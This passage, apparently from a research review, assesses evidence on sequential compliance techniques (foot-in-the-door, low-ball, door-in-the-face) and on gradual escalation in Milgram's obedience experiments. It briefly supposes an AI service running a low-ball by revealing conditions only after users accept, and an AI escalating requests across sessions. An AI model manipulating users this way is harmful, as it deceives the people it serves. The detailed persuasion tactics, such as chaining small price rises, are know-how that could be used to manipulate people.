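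Burger and Guadagno (2003) found in *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure* that students with a clear idea of who they were agreed more often to join a food drive for the homeless if they had signed a letter on the subject a few days before. This suggests that some people use a small request as a cue to act on a settled view of themselves, which is closer to consistency than to learning something new about their character.

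Commitment ties people to a particular position because they have taken it, especially if they did so freely and in front of someone else. It is narrower than a general wish to be consistent. Door-to-door sellers exploit it with a technique called "four walls". They ask several questions, such as whether a healthy life is worth living and whether the body needs vitamins, and then offer a vitamin supplement that the customer can't refuse without seeming to contradict those answers.

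Dolinski reports a test by Guéguen, Joule and colleagues (2013), in which a young woman asked men in the street to take home a 45-question survey about food. In the control group, 30% agreed. Among men who first answered eight questions about odd jobs in the home, 60% agreed when the questions invited a "no" and over 83% when they invited a "yes". Odd jobs have nothing to do with food, so the men were not defending a position they had taken. Dolinski suggests that repeating "yes" makes it easier to say again, an effect that should be gone by the next day. The researchers counted promises to complete the survey, not completed surveys. No group answered just one question about odd jobs, so the experiment can't show whether the later questions added anything.

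### The dispute over cognitive dissonance

The best-known theory of consistency is Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance (1957). It holds that people feel discomfort when their thoughts conflict with each other or with their behaviour, and that they often reduce it by changing their minds. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues) describes the classic experiment, in which Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) paid people either $1 or $20 to tell someone that a boring task was interesting. Those paid $1 were more likely to say afterwards that they had found it interesting because, unlike those paid $20, they did not have a good enough reason to lie.

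Later researchers usually varied choice instead of money. In this procedure, called induced compliance, people write an essay against their own opinion. Researchers tell some of them that they are free to refuse and simply tell the others to write it. Croyle and Cooper (1983) found that people who had a choice changed their opinions much more, but each group had only ten people.

*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports an improved version of the experiment, run in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. The researchers recruited 4,898 students and analysed the answers of 3,822. In most laboratories, two groups wrote arguments for higher tuition fees, one with a free choice and one without. A third group had a free choice but suggested other policies for the university to look into. Everyone then rated their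 support for the fee increase from 1 to 9.

Average support was 2.60 among students who had chosen to argue for higher fees and 2.66 among those who were required to. The difference was −0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04, so any benefit of choice must be very small. Support in the third group was 2.14, so writing the arguments shifted opinion by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Even after arguing for the increase, students still firmly opposed it on average.

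Critics replied that the experiment had not really removed choice. Students who had to write the essay rated their freedom to decline at 4.44 out of 9, compared with 6.50 for those who had a choice. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones (2024) argued that 4.44 is near the middle of the scale, so both groups may have felt free enough for dissonance to occur. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) answered in *When Replication Fails* that nine earlier studies had even higher ratings in their low-choice groups, and that psychologists had still interpreted those studies as support for the theory.

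Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) reanalysed the data in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, using how free students said they felt, regardless of their group. Among students who argued for the unpopular policy, only those who reported feeling very free moved towards it. But as Sleegers and colleagues point out, this is a correlation. Students with strong opinions may have felt less free when writing against them and also been harder to persuade.

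Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones also suggested that a short task before the essay could have weakened the effect. Sleegers and colleagues replied that people are nearly always doing something beforehand, so an effect this fragile would hardly ever occur in everyday life. They also examined 104 earlier experiments of this type and found a median of 13.5 people per group. An experiment needs about 86 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a typical effect in social psychology. None of the earlier ones had that many, so their results are a weak basis for rejecting the new one. Buttlar and colleagues, who include Vaidis, still think the theory survives and the procedure needs revision.

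The replication measured students' opinions and included no second, larger request, so it did not test foot-in-the-door. The students also argued for something most of them opposed, whereas foot-in-the-door experiments usually involve causes that people already favour. The replication's results therefore do not affect the evidence that a small request raises compliance.

The result does matter for the explanations, because self-perception theory, like dissonance theory, predicts that people will change more when they feel free to choose. An instruction gives them an outside reason for what they did. The payment and lost-wallet experiments rely on the same reasoning. Both are single experiments from the 1970s, and a much larger test in a related setting found no such pattern, so they deserve less confidence than the large differences between their groups suggest.

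It is also unclear what changed the students' minds. Vaidis and colleagues found that writing in favour of the increase made students more uncomfortable, and they argue that self-perception cannot explain this. But the most uncomfortable students were the least favourable to higher fees, so discomfort does not seem to have caused the change. The students may instead have persuaded themselves by thinking of good arguments. Wearing a badge or answering a survey gives people much less opportunity to do that.

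### A changed view of what helping costs

Rittle (1981) proposed that doing a small favour changes how people see helping rather than how they see themselves. Someone offered help may not want it or may even become hostile, but a person who helps once and receives a smile learns that such reactions are unlikely.

In Rittle's experiment, which Dolinski describes, some participants found a child in the waiting room struggling with a vending machine. Most helped without being asked, and the rest helped when the child asked. On a questionnaire soon afterwards, their ratings of their own altruism were about the same as the control group's, but they were less inclined to think that people who help strangers run into problems. This supports Rittle, but most of these participants had not granted a request. The participants may also have come to see themselves as obliging, or as supporters of good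 causes, without thinking of themselves as more altruistic.

Eisenberg, Cialdini and colleagues (1987) tried to decide between the theories by studying children. They reasoned that children under seven cannot yet use their past behaviour to predict what they will do. They gave children six coupons to exchange for toys and asked them to donate one to poor children. A day or two later, the children could either play with toys or sort coloured paper for children in hospital. The earlier request made no difference at age five or six, had a borderline effect at seven or eight and clearly increased helping at ten or eleven. Dolinski objects that young children may be equally unable to revise their beliefs about helping, in which case the result fits Rittle's theory just as well.

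### Reactance

Reactance works against all of these processes. It can explain the backlash that Chartrand and colleagues found when the same person immediately made a second request, since two requests in a row from one person look like pressure. Self-perception does not easily explain why a new requester or a two-day wait prevented the backlash, because people had done the same favour in every case.

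Reactance has little chance to develop in most foot-in-the-door experiments. In the lawn sign experiment, for example, the two requests seemed unconnected, so residents had no pattern to notice. Someone who receives ten requests of increasing size from the same source is much more likely to see where they lead. An AI system that deals with a person over many sessions would be such a source, although the gaps between sessions might weaken the reaction.

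None of these experiments varied the number of earlier requests, so the predictions in the table are inferences from each mechanism. They assume that the same requester makes all ten requests and that each request is slightly larger than the last.

| Mechanism | Compliance by the tenth request | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Self-perception | Grows, then levels off | Each favour is more evidence of being helpful, but adds less once the belief is firm |
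| Consistency | Levels off, or grows if people compare each request only with the last | Past behaviour sets a standard, which may rise with each step |
| Commitment | Grows if all the requests serve one undertaking | Stopping would mean abandoning a position already taken |
| Changed view of costs | Levels off, or falls after a bad experience | People soon learn what helping involves |
| Reactance | Falls once the person notices the pattern | The requests begin to look like pressure |

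## Changing the offer: low-ball and door-in-the-face

In a low-ball, someone agrees to an act before learning that the terms are worse, so the first agreement is based on incomplete information. An AI service does this when it reveals a condition only after the user has accepted. Foot-in-the-door doesn't require withholding information. For example, the Palo Alto residents who put up a small sign knew what they had agreed to.

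Robert Cialdini, John Cacioppo and two colleagues (1978) had noticed car salesmen using the low-ball and tested it on students. They asked students to take part in a psychology experiment and told the control group from the start that it began at 7:00 in the morning. The low-ball group heard about the early start only after saying yes, and then had to confirm. In the low-ball group 56% agreed and 53% (18 of 34) turned up, compared with 31% and 24% (7 of 29) in the control group. The 29-point gap in attendance has a 95% margin of error of about 23 points, so its size is uncertain. But nearly everyone in the low-ball group who confirmed also turned up, so they were not just agreeing out of politeness.

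In a second experiment, students agreed to display charity posters in their rooms and then learned they had to fetch them from the ground floor within the hour. Six out of ten fetched them, compared with two out of ten of those who knew this from the start.

The third experiment offered students a choice between two studies, with two hours of course credit for the less attractive one and one hour for the other. Most students (81%) chose the less attractive study. The experimenters then said there had been a mistake and both studies earned one hour of credit. After hearing this, 61% of the group still chose the less attractive study, compared with 31% of the control group. When the experimenters had pressed students to pick it initially, 41% stayed with it. Cialdini and colleagues concluded that the technique depends on people feeling that the first decision was their own.

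### Adding up nineteen comparisons

Burger and Caputo (2015), in *The low-ball compliance procedure*, pooled the participants from 19 comparisons in English-language journals. In the low-ball groups 53.7% complied, compared with 32.6% in the control groups, an odds ratio of 2.41. The individual results range from 15 percentage points below the control group, in a 1979 study of buyers, to 71 points above it, in a 1987 experiment on getting smokers to cut down on tobacco.

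Adding together the participants from different studies can produce an effect that none of the studies found. Suppose one study makes an easy request, which 80% of people grant with or without a low-ball, and another makes a hard request, which 20% grant either way. If the first study has 90 people in its low-ball group and 10 in its control group, and the second has the reverse, the combined compliance rates are 74% with the low-ball and 26% without it. The low-ball appears to work, but only because most of the people who received it also received the easy request.

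The method also lets large studies dominate the result, and two of the 19 comparisons contain a third of the participants. Treating all the studies as one big experiment hides how much their results differ, which makes the average look more certain than it is.

In this case the method did little damage, because most studies had low-ball and control groups of similar size. The average of the 19 separate gaps is 22 points, close to the 21 points from the totals. Comparing each low-ball group only with its own control group gives an odds ratio of about 2.8, slightly higher than the published one. (The rows of the published table also contain 20 more people in each group than the totals printed below them. Correcting this lowers the rates to about 53% and 32%.)

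*A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of the low-ball compliance-gaining procedure* (2016) covered 23 studies with 4,733 participants and calculated weighted averages across studies instead of pooling participants. The average odds ratio was 2.47, almost the same as Burger and Caputo's, and the average *r* was .16. These averages imply slightly different effects. If half of all participants agree, the odds ratio corresponds to about 61% agreement with the low-ball and 39% without it, and the correlation to 58% and 42%. The effect was larger when the target request took more effort and when it came after a delay. The delay result suggests that a low-ball agreement can still bind people some time later, although it comes from comparing different studies.

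### Doubts about some of the studies

Three of Burger and Caputo's 19 comparisons come from two papers by Nicolas Guéguen, a French marketing researcher whose data other psychologists have questioned for years. Nick Brown and James Heathers criticized ten of his studies in a 2017 report. In 2019 the editors of one journal warned readers about the reliability of the data in six of his papers (Darnon and Klein, *Expression of Concern Regarding Six Articles by Dr. Nicolas Guéguen*). His university cleared him of wrongdoing the same year.

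*Social Influence* has since reviewed all the work Guéguen had published there and decided to flag four papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Bust size and hitchhiking author to earn four more expressions of concern* (2024). In February 2025, *Perceptual and Motor Skills* retracted five of his papers, two of them about whether touching people makes them more compliant. The editors cited implausible methods and data, among other problems. Brown believes the problem affects dozens of Guéguen's papers and perhaps a hundred or more, as Retraction Watch's *Five studies from “Bust Size and Hitchhiking” author retracted* (2025) reports.

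None of these notices covers Guéguen's two low-ball papers. One of these papers appeared in *Social Influence* in 2014 and was not among the four that the journal flagged, but Brown said that most of Guéguen's other papers there had the same problems. Subtracting the two papers' three comparisons from the published totals leaves 367 of 664 people (55.3%) complying in the low-ball groups and 204 of 585 (34.9%) in the control groups. With the corrected totals, the figures are about 54% and 34%. The gap remains about 20 points either way, so the low-ball effect does not depend on Guéguen's data.

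Some narrower claims do depend on them. The 2014 paper reported that the low-ball works even when the request is deviant. Guéguen also led the experiment in which men who had answered "yes" to a series of questions became more willing to take home a food survey. The 2016 meta-analysis is not fully independent of this work either, because Guéguen is one of its four authors, according to LabPsy's *Pascual Alexandre*, a publication list from a psychology laboratory in Bordeaux.

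Research on a related technique, telling people that they are free to refuse a request, gives a more general reason for caution. Several earlier studies had found that this increased compliance. Fillon, Souchet and colleagues (2023), in *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique*, rated such studies for risk of bias and judged only seven to be at low risk. Those seven gave a Hedges' *g* of 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.40, so they provide no good evidence of an effect. Burger and Caputo did not rate the low-ball studies for risk of bias, and they included only published ones. The true low-ball effect could plausibly be somewhat below 20 points.

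### Small rises and large ones

The size of the price rise seems to matter a great deal. Wang, Brownstein and Katzev (1989) asked a control group to give $2 to the American Cancer Society. They asked others for a smaller amount, then told those who agreed about a special cancer programme and asked them for the rest of the $2. Burger and Caputo report how many people gave the full sum.

| First request | Final request | Rise | Gave $2 |
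|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | $2 | 33% | 40.5% (15 of 37) |
| $1 | $2 | 100% | 18.9% (7 of 37) |
| 50 cents | $2 | 300% | 10.8% (4 of 37) |
| $2 (control group) | – | – | 26.3% (10 of 38) |

Only the group with the smallest rise did better than the control group, and its 14-point advantage has a margin of error of about 21 points, so this experiment alone can't show that small rises work. The decline from 40.5% to 10.8% is much harder to attribute to chance, but it may not be due to the size of the rise alone, because the groups with larger rises also started from a lower price. Someone who has agreed to 50 cents has committed to less than someone who has agreed to $1.50, and may feel that 50 cents is a respectable gift. The special programme also makes the second request look somewhat like a separate act, which would make this a foot-in-the-door experiment carried out in one conversation.

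Burger and Caputo looked for the same pattern in other studies. They could use only those that quantified the size of the request, for example in dollars or numbers of questions, and they divided the comparisons at an increase of 50%. In the five comparisons with larger increases, compliance was 27.6% in the low-ball groups and 35.5% in the control groups. These five include every comparison in which the low-ball failed to raise compliance. In the two with smaller increases, compliance was 60.3% in the low-ball groups and 47.6% in the control groups.

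The first pair of figures probably overstates the harm of large rises because it adds up participants across studies. Wang and colleagues' study had low compliance and contributed twice as many people to the low-ball total as to the control total, which pulled the low-ball rate down. The five separate gaps average about 5 points in the control group's favour, not 8, and even the 8-point gap could be due to chance. The individual results also differ. Katzev and Brownstein (1988) raised one request from 25 maths questions to 75 and another from 3 to 10. Compliance was 17 points higher than in the control group for one of these low-balls and 13 points lower for the other. The data suggest that large rises don't help, but are too limited to show that such rises backfire.

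Large changes can still work when the terms involve something other than an amount. In an experiment by Burger and Petty (1981), students agreed to take part in a study for course credit and then learned that they would receive none. Of these students, 55% still agreed, compared with 20% of the control group.

Burger and Caputo suggest two reasons a large price increase might fail. People may see it as a trick, which would provoke reactance. They may also use the first price as a reference point and accept only prices fairly close to it. Raising a raffle ticket from $5 to $15 could fail for both reasons. No experiment has tested either explanation directly.

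If small rises succeed where large ones fail, a requester might do better to divide a large rise into several small ones. Five rises of a third each would take a request from 50 cents to just over $2, and each might seem reasonable to people who compare it with the last price they accepted. But none of the studies in Burger and Caputo's table tested such a chain, and its success would depend on how many people dropped out at each step. Suppose 80% of people agree to give 50 cents. If 90% of those remaining accept each rise, 47% will reach the end, well above the 26% in Wang and colleagues' control group. If only 75% accept each rise, 19% will reach the end, and the requester would have done better to ask for $2 at the start. Testing a single small rise can't show which rate is more realistic, because people may become more willing or more suspicious with each step.

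### Why people keep to a worse deal

Cialdini and colleagues attributed the low-ball effect to commitment to the act. Once people have freely decided to do something, they resist changing their minds even when it becomes more burdensome. This fits the finding that the effect is weaker when people are pressured into the first decision.

Burger and Petty proposed that people feel committed to the person who asked them. In their experiment with the missing course credit, a different researcher sometimes made the second request. Of the 20 students in that group, 14 agreed at first, but only 3 agreed again once the credit was no longer offered. When the same researcher made both requests, 13 agreed at first and 11 agreed again. If students had been committed only to the act, the change of researcher should not have mattered.

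In another of their experiments, a man asked students to hang up a poster for a multiple sclerosis charity, then said he had run out. Ten or fifteen minutes later, either he or someone else asked them to volunteer for the charity that evening. The earlier agreement increased volunteering only when the same man asked. Volunteering was a new act, so commitment to hanging up a poster can't easily explain the result. Students may have felt that they still owed the man a favour.

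Another possibility is that people worry that backing out would make them look mean or insincere. Burger and Cornelius (2003) tested this by interrupting some people before they could answer the first request. The interrupted people complied with the less attractive second request significantly less often than those who had said yes aloud. However, saying yes aloud could also strengthen people's commitment to the act or to the requester.

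A study by Konrad Maj (2002) also points towards the relationship. A bookseller offered students exam materials for $15 at the beginning of a class and returned at the end to say the price was $20. When he apologised sincerely for the mistake, 62.5% still bought the materials, compared with about 34% of students who had heard the true price from the start. When he merely announced the correction, just under 25% did. Maj got similar results when he repeated the experiment.

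Burger and Caputo think all three processes contribute. The evidence is clearest that the requester matters in the low-ball, whereas foot-in-the-door also works when a different person makes the second request. People who agree to a low-ball offer haven't yet done what they agreed to, so backing out would let down the person who asked.

### Door-in-the-face

In door-in-the-face, the requester also changes the offer, but makes it easier. The best-known experiments are by Cialdini and colleagues (1975), who approached students on a university campus. They asked a control group to take juvenile offenders on a two-hour trip to the zoo, and about 17% agreed. Before asking another group the same thing, they asked them to counsel juvenile offenders for two hours a week for at least two years. Everyone refused, and 50% then agreed to the zoo trip.

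Cialdini and colleagues explained the door-in-the-face effect as reciprocal concessions. People generally feel obliged to return favours, and a requester who gives up a large demand appears to have made a concession. The other person reciprocates by granting the smaller request.

The experiments ruled out some simpler explanations. When experimenters described both options together and let students choose, only 25% agreed to the zoo trip, so the effect did not come only from the trip seeming easy by comparison. A later experiment showed that persistence alone was not enough either. Experimenters asked one group to take the young people to a museum and then, whatever the answer, to the zoo. A third agreed to the zoo trip, the same rate as in the control group.

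*Does social psychology persist over half a century?* (Genschow, Westfal and colleagues, 2021) repeated this later experiment in Germany. The researchers approached 410 people on the Cologne campus, compared with 72 in the original, according to Genschow's article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Extracts from the paper on the annotation site Hypothesis (2021) give the results.

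| Requests | Agreed to zoo trip, 1975 | Agreed to zoo trip, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Large request refused, then zoo trip | 54.1% | 51.3% |
| Similar request, then zoo trip | 33.3% | 29.6% |
| Zoo trip only (control group) | 33.3% | 37.9% |

The replication supports the original finding. The gap between the first group and the control group was 13 points, down from 21, and chance would produce a difference that large only about 3% of the time (*p* = .034). As in 1975, the similar request did not raise compliance, which the reciprocal-concession explanation predicts.

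Genschow and colleagues left out anyone who accepted the large request. Anyone willing to counsel offenders for two years would probably also spend two hours at the zoo, so leaving these people out makes door-in-the-face look slightly weaker than it is, whereas leaving people out inflates the foot-in-the-door effect. The participants were students, mostly women, who had been willing to stop and talk, so the results provide little evidence about other groups. FORRT's *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, an entry in a database of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the 1975 study.

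### Agreeing and doing

The average effect of door-in-the-face across many experiments is small. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* estimated it at *r* = .15 in 1984, almost the same as foot-in-the-door. In *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy*, Feeley, Anker and Aloe (2012) found an *r* of .126 for verbal agreement and .052 for behaviour, though the effect on behaviour was not statistically significant. The *50 year review of the door in the face message strategy* raised these estimates to .14 and .08, both significant.

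If half of all participants comply, an *r* of .14 means that 57% comply with the technique and 43% without it, and an *r* of .08 means 54% and 46%. So the technique gets more people to say yes, but perhaps half of that advantage disappears by the time they have to do something. The comparison is rough because the two averages come from different experiments. Even so, the drop contrasts with the 7:00 experiment, where the low-ball's advantage was as large for turning up as for agreeing.

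The 2025 review also found that the technique's effect on behaviour has grown over time, while its effect on verbal agreement has not changed. For verbal agreement, the technique worked better with students and with requests that few people in the control group granted. For behaviour, it worked better with requests for money than with requests to volunteer.

### What a refusal leaves behind

The effect of a refusal fades quickly. Cann, Sherman and Elkes (1975) telephoned people and asked them to spend two hours counting cars for a road safety organisation. After most had refused, the callers asked them to hand out 15 brochures to friends. Nearly 90% agreed when the second request came immediately, compared with 62% of the control group. When it came seven to ten days later, only 50% agreed. The 1984 meta-analysis also found that door-in-the-face, unlike foot-in-the-door, works only after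 a short delay.

This is hard to reconcile with the reciprocal-concession explanation, since people often return favours after months or years. If people were repaying concessions, we would also expect larger concessions to produce more compliance, but they don't. O'Keefe and Figge (1997) suggested instead that refusing a good cause makes people feel guilty and that granting a smaller request relieves the guilt. Guilt fades with time, which accounts for the effect of delay. Guilt also explains why the technique works better for charities than for businesses, since few people feel guilty about refusing to buy something. But helping anyone should relieve guilt, so this explanation doesn't account for why the effect disappears when a different person makes the second request. Feeley and colleagues preferred a third explanation, in which refusing reminds people that they ought to help those who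 deserve it.

Door-in-the-face's need for the same requester may also explain why Snyder and Cunningham saw no such benefit after people turned down a 50-question survey. Their second request was on behalf of a different organisation.

Refusing a large request can also make people less likely to agree to a smaller, dubious one. Magdalena Paska (2002) asked drivers at a supermarket to sign a petition against separate parking spaces for disabled people. Of those asked only to sign, 37.5% did, compared with 12.5% of those who had first refused to collect signatures for it. In a second experiment, a third of students signed a petition against public support for the homeless when that was the only request, but none signed after refusing to join a protest on the subject. Perhaps the larger request made people think about what they were supporting. If so, starting with an extreme request would make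 people less likely to act against their principles.

For ordinary favours, though, a refusal can raise later compliance just as an agreement can, so requests don't have to go from small to large to be effective. Dolinski (2011) examined both responses in an experiment with 400 students. One request was to complete a survey for a blind student, and the other was to record five pages of a textbook for him. About half of students would agree to each. Everyone received both requests, in either order, with the second made immediately or two to three days later.

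| Answer to first request | Second request at once | Second request after 2–3 days |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 60% (59 of 98) | 76% (74 of 97) |
| Refused | 58% (59 of 102) | 39% (40 of 103) |

Waiting before the second request increased compliance after an agreement but reduced it after a refusal. Among students who had just refused, 58% granted the second request, compared with 49% of students who received the same requests first. This is striking because people who refuse are normally less obliging, yet they agreed at least as often. A requester who waited after each agreement and tried again at once after each refusal could expect about 67% to grant the second request, even though the two requests were the same size. In a longer series, a refusal would not have to end the influence either, since the requester could ask for something smaller and continue from there.

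## Long sequences of requests and the Milgram experiments

Premise 2 is that further steps add to the shift produced by earlier ones. The argument from small steps depends heavily on this premise, but few experiments have tested it, and most of those compare two preparatory requests with one. In Stanley Milgram's much better known obedience experiments, people followed up to thirty instructions in a row, but Milgram never varied the number of steps.

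### Two preparatory requests instead of one

The simplest test of compounding adds one more request to the usual foot-in-the-door sequence. In what Goldman, Creason and McCall (1981) called the "two-feet-in-the-door" procedure, the requester makes a small request, then a somewhat larger one, and then the target request. Grzyb and Doliński (2017), in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, cite the 1981 experiment as evidence that repeated steps are highly effective. But the result supports premise 2 only if the longer sequence produces more compliance than a single small request before the target, not just more than a control group.

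*Binding communication applied at recycling*, a French study of household waste, tested a method that combines getting people to perform a small act with a persuasive message on the same subject. The researchers asked one group for a single preparatory act, another for two weakly committing acts, and a third for two strongly committing acts. Six weeks later, participants in all three groups reported sorting their waste differently. The effects grew with the number of acts and with their importance.

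This directly supports premise 2, and the effect lasted much longer than a single conversation. However, the researchers relied on people's own reports of their recycling, and someone who has committed to recycling twice has more reason to exaggerate. The strongly committing pair also differed from the single act in both number and importance, so only the weakly committing pair shows the effect of repetition by itself. Souchet and Girandola (2013) also used two preparatory acts, this time to encourage energy saving.

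Small experiments can't reliably measure how much a second small request adds to compliance. Suppose 40% of people agree after one small request and 50% after two. An experiment would need about 385 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Foot-in-the-door experiments typically have a few dozen per group, so they could easily miss the effect of a second small request, even if it adds as much as the first. When they do find a significant difference, it will often be an overestimate.

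### Two influences that did not add up

Bell, Cholerton and colleagues (1994) tested a different kind of sequence while collecting door to door for an AIDS charity. They asked some people to sign a petition for state support of AIDS programmes before asking for money, as in ordinary foot-in-the-door. They gave others a brochure of "life-saving information", a technique called pregiving that relies on people's wish to return a favour. Two more groups got both the petition request and the brochure, in opposite orders.

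| Before the request for money | Donated |
|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 10.1% |
| Petition | 23.1% |
| Brochure | 23.1% |
| Brochure, then petition | 9.5% |
| Petition, then brochure | 20.1% |

Each technique raised donations by 13 percentage points when used alone. If the effects had added up, about 36% of people would have donated after both. Instead, the combination had no effect when the brochure came first, and did no better than a single technique in the other order. A textbook figure from Macmillan describes the combination as ineffective, which is true only for the brochure-first order.

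Bell and colleagues had expected giving the brochure before the petition to fail, because signing the petition would repay the favour of the brochure before anyone asked for money. Self-perception theory could also explain the failure, since the gift gives people an outside reason for signing. Neither idea explains why giving the brochure after the petition did no better than the petition alone.

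The experiment doesn't directly test a second small request, because a brochure is a gift. But it shows that two steps that each work alone can cancel each other out, and that whether they do can depend on their order. Predicting the effect of a long sequence by adding up the effects of its parts could therefore give a badly wrong answer.

### Milgram's thirty switches

In the early 1960s, Milgram recruited volunteers for what they believed was a study of punishment and learning. Each volunteer played the teacher, and an actor played the learner. The experimenter told the teacher to give the learner an electric shock for each mistake and to move up one switch each time. The machine had thirty switches, from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The shocks were fake, and the learner's grunts, protests and demands for release followed a script. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to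 four set phrases, or prods, beginning with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on".

In one of the best-known versions, 26 of 40 people (65%) went to 450 volts. That was two steps beyond a switch labelled as a danger of severe shock (Smith, 2017, *New Milgram replication in Poland*). Other versions had very different results. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions, with 740 participants in total, and found that 43.6% went to the end.

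Stephen Gilbert (1981) argued that the gradual series of shocks helped produce the obedience in Milgram's experiments. Each shock was only slightly stronger than the last, so people had no obvious point to stop. Someone who refused to give 165 volts would have to explain, at least to themselves, why 150 had been acceptable. Gilbert compared the procedure to the foot-in-the-door technique repeated many times, and asked what people would have done if the experimenter had demanded a severe shock at the start.

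The steps also shrink in relative terms. The second shock is twice as strong as the first, but the last is only 3% stronger than the one before it. From the fourth switch onwards, every increase is a third or less. In low-ball experiments, small increases seemed to work better than large ones.

The argument is plausible, but Milgram's results can't confirm it. He had no group that was told to give 450 volts immediately, so nobody knows how much of the 65% was due to the gradual increase. Grzyb and Doliński suggest that the same process helps explain Nazi crimes, since someone who had painted a Star of David on a Jewish shop window could more easily be persuaded to throw a stone through it. But they acknowledge in the same passage that nobody had yet demonstrated Gilbert's interpretation of the Milgram experiments.

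### Demanding a strong shock at once

Dolinski and Grzyb have tried to test Gilbert's idea directly. In 2016 they published an experiment that compared the gradual series with an immediate demand for a strong shock, and they cited it a year later when they wrote that the interpretation still lacked empirical support. For ethical reasons, their work on obedience stops at the tenth switch, 150 volts. Grzyb and Dolinski (2020) tested the hypothesis again in two studies in *Multiple Feet-in-the-Door and Obedience*. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) reviewed the explanations for obedience in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*. They listed Gilbert's among several others and did not say that any experiment had confirmed it.

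So the researchers who have most directly tested whether gradual steps increase obedience do not claim to have shown that they do. This counts against using Milgram as evidence for premise 2, but it does not show that the steps have no effect.

A gradual series gives people more opportunities to refuse. Someone told to give 150 volts immediately makes one decision, whereas someone who starts at 15 volts makes ten and hears the learner's cries along the way. If 1% of those remaining refused at each switch, about 90% would give the tenth shock. The series might therefore make people more willing to give each shock without increasing obedience overall, because the extra warnings and chances to stop cancel out the gain.

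Sample size is also a problem. If 90% of people obey in the gradual series, a comparison with 40 people per group can reliably detect a difference only if obedience in the other group is about 65% or lower. Grzyb and Dolinski's 2025 experiment had groups of this size. Some participants taught the learner before testing him, and others only tested him. Nine of the 40 who had taught him refused to complete the ten steps, compared with four of the 40 who had not, but the difference was not statistically significant.

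People will also follow orders to hurt someone when the shocks don't escalate. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* matched the shocks to each participant's own pain threshold. Of the 70 answers from participants explaining why they had not deliberately disobeyed, 31 mentioned helping science. Other participants said that people should follow orders, or that the pain was no worse than they would accept themselves. This kind of obedience therefore doesn't require gradual steps, but they might still matter when the final act is much worse.

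### Refusals at 150 volts

Dominic Packer's *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2008) analysed eight versions of the experiment. In every one, people were most likely to stop at 150 volts, when the learner first asked to be released. If people had no obvious place to stop, refusals should have been spread fairly evenly along the series. The versions with less obedience overall also had more refusals at 150 volts, but not at any other point. The learner's increasingly loud expressions of pain had no such relationship with refusal.

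The shock at 150 volts is 15 volts stronger than the one before it, like every other shock in the series, but at this point the learner withdraws consent. People still noticed this after nine earlier steps, and many of those who ever refused did so then. Packer's finding suggests a narrower version of Gilbert's argument, in which people continue while each step resembles the last but reconsider when a step differs in kind. The results of a pilot study fit this too. According to Macmillan's *Results for Some of Milgram’s Experimental Conditions*, everyone gave the maximum shock when they could hear nothing from the learner, though they also had much less reason to think they were hurting anyone.

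Because the 150-volt point was important in Milgram's experiment, Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, designed a less distressing version around it. He stopped the experiment as soon as people either refused to continue after the learner's protest or began to go on. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority* describes the other safeguards, which included screening out people who might react badly and telling participants several times that they could leave and keep the money.

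In Burger's experiment, 70% of people continued past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's (Medical Xpress, 2008). The difference was not statistically significant. With about 40 people in each group, the 12.5-point gap has a margin of error of about 18 points, so obedience may have fallen considerably or not at all.

Burger argued that the result can also be used to estimate how many people would have given the final shock, because 79% of those who passed 150 volts in Milgram's experiment went to the end. Applying this rate to the 70% in Burger's experiment gives about 55%. This estimate assumes that the last twenty steps would affect people today as they did in the 1960s, and Burger's experiment provides no evidence about those steps.

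The 79% is not enough to show that obedience builds momentum. Of Milgram's 40 participants, seven stopped by 150 volts and only seven more stopped over the next twenty steps. But the 33 people who remained after 150 volts were more obedient than average to begin with, so refusals could become rarer even if the earlier steps had changed nobody.

The Polish replications measure something different from Burger's, although they seem to show more obedience. In one, 90% of 80 people pressed the last of ten buttons, according to Medical Xpress (2017). In *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, 35 of 40 did. Someone who gave the tenth shock, heard the learner ask to be released and then refused the eleventh would count as disobedient in Burger's experiment but fully obedient in the Polish ones. Grzyb and Dolinski's 2025 version removed the learner's demand for release. High rates in these experiments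 are therefore weak evidence about whether people continue after the point where refusals were most common.

### Authority, prods and time

Milgram used the same thirty switches in each version of his experiment, but obedience varied enormously. The first four rows of this table come from Macmillan, and the last two from Milgram's *Obedience to Authority* (1974).

| Situation | Gave the maximum shock |
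|---|---|
| Someone else gave the shocks while the participant assisted | 92.5% |
| Learner in another room, protesting aloud | 62.5% |
| Same procedure in an ordinary office building | 47.5% |
| Learner in the same room | 40% |
| Experimenter gave instructions by telephone | About 20% |
| Participant chose the level of each shock | 2.5% |

All the groups had the same gradual series available, so it can't explain these differences. In the condition in the last row, participants could have moved up the switches one at a time, but nobody told them to, and only one in 40 reached the top. Having small steps available isn't enough to get people to climb them unless someone keeps asking.

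Haslam and colleagues coded the versions on 14 features and found that eight affected obedience. These included how directive and legitimate the experimenter was, how close the learner and experimenter were to the participant, and whether other people encouraged disobedience. The size of the steps never changed, so it could not be one of the features. Comparing the versions therefore cannot show whether the gradual series was essential to Milgram's results or contributed nothing.

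More recent work also points to the experimenter's presence. Dolinski and Grzyb describe participants as caught between two things they want to avoid, hurting the learner and defying the experimenter (Medical Xpress, 2024). They found that obedience increases when the experimenter is nearby and decreases when the learner is. Grzyb and Dolinski also report that, across versions of Milgram's experiment, an average of 54.6% of participants gave the maximum shock when they had to confront the experimenter to stop, compared with 11.3% when they did not.

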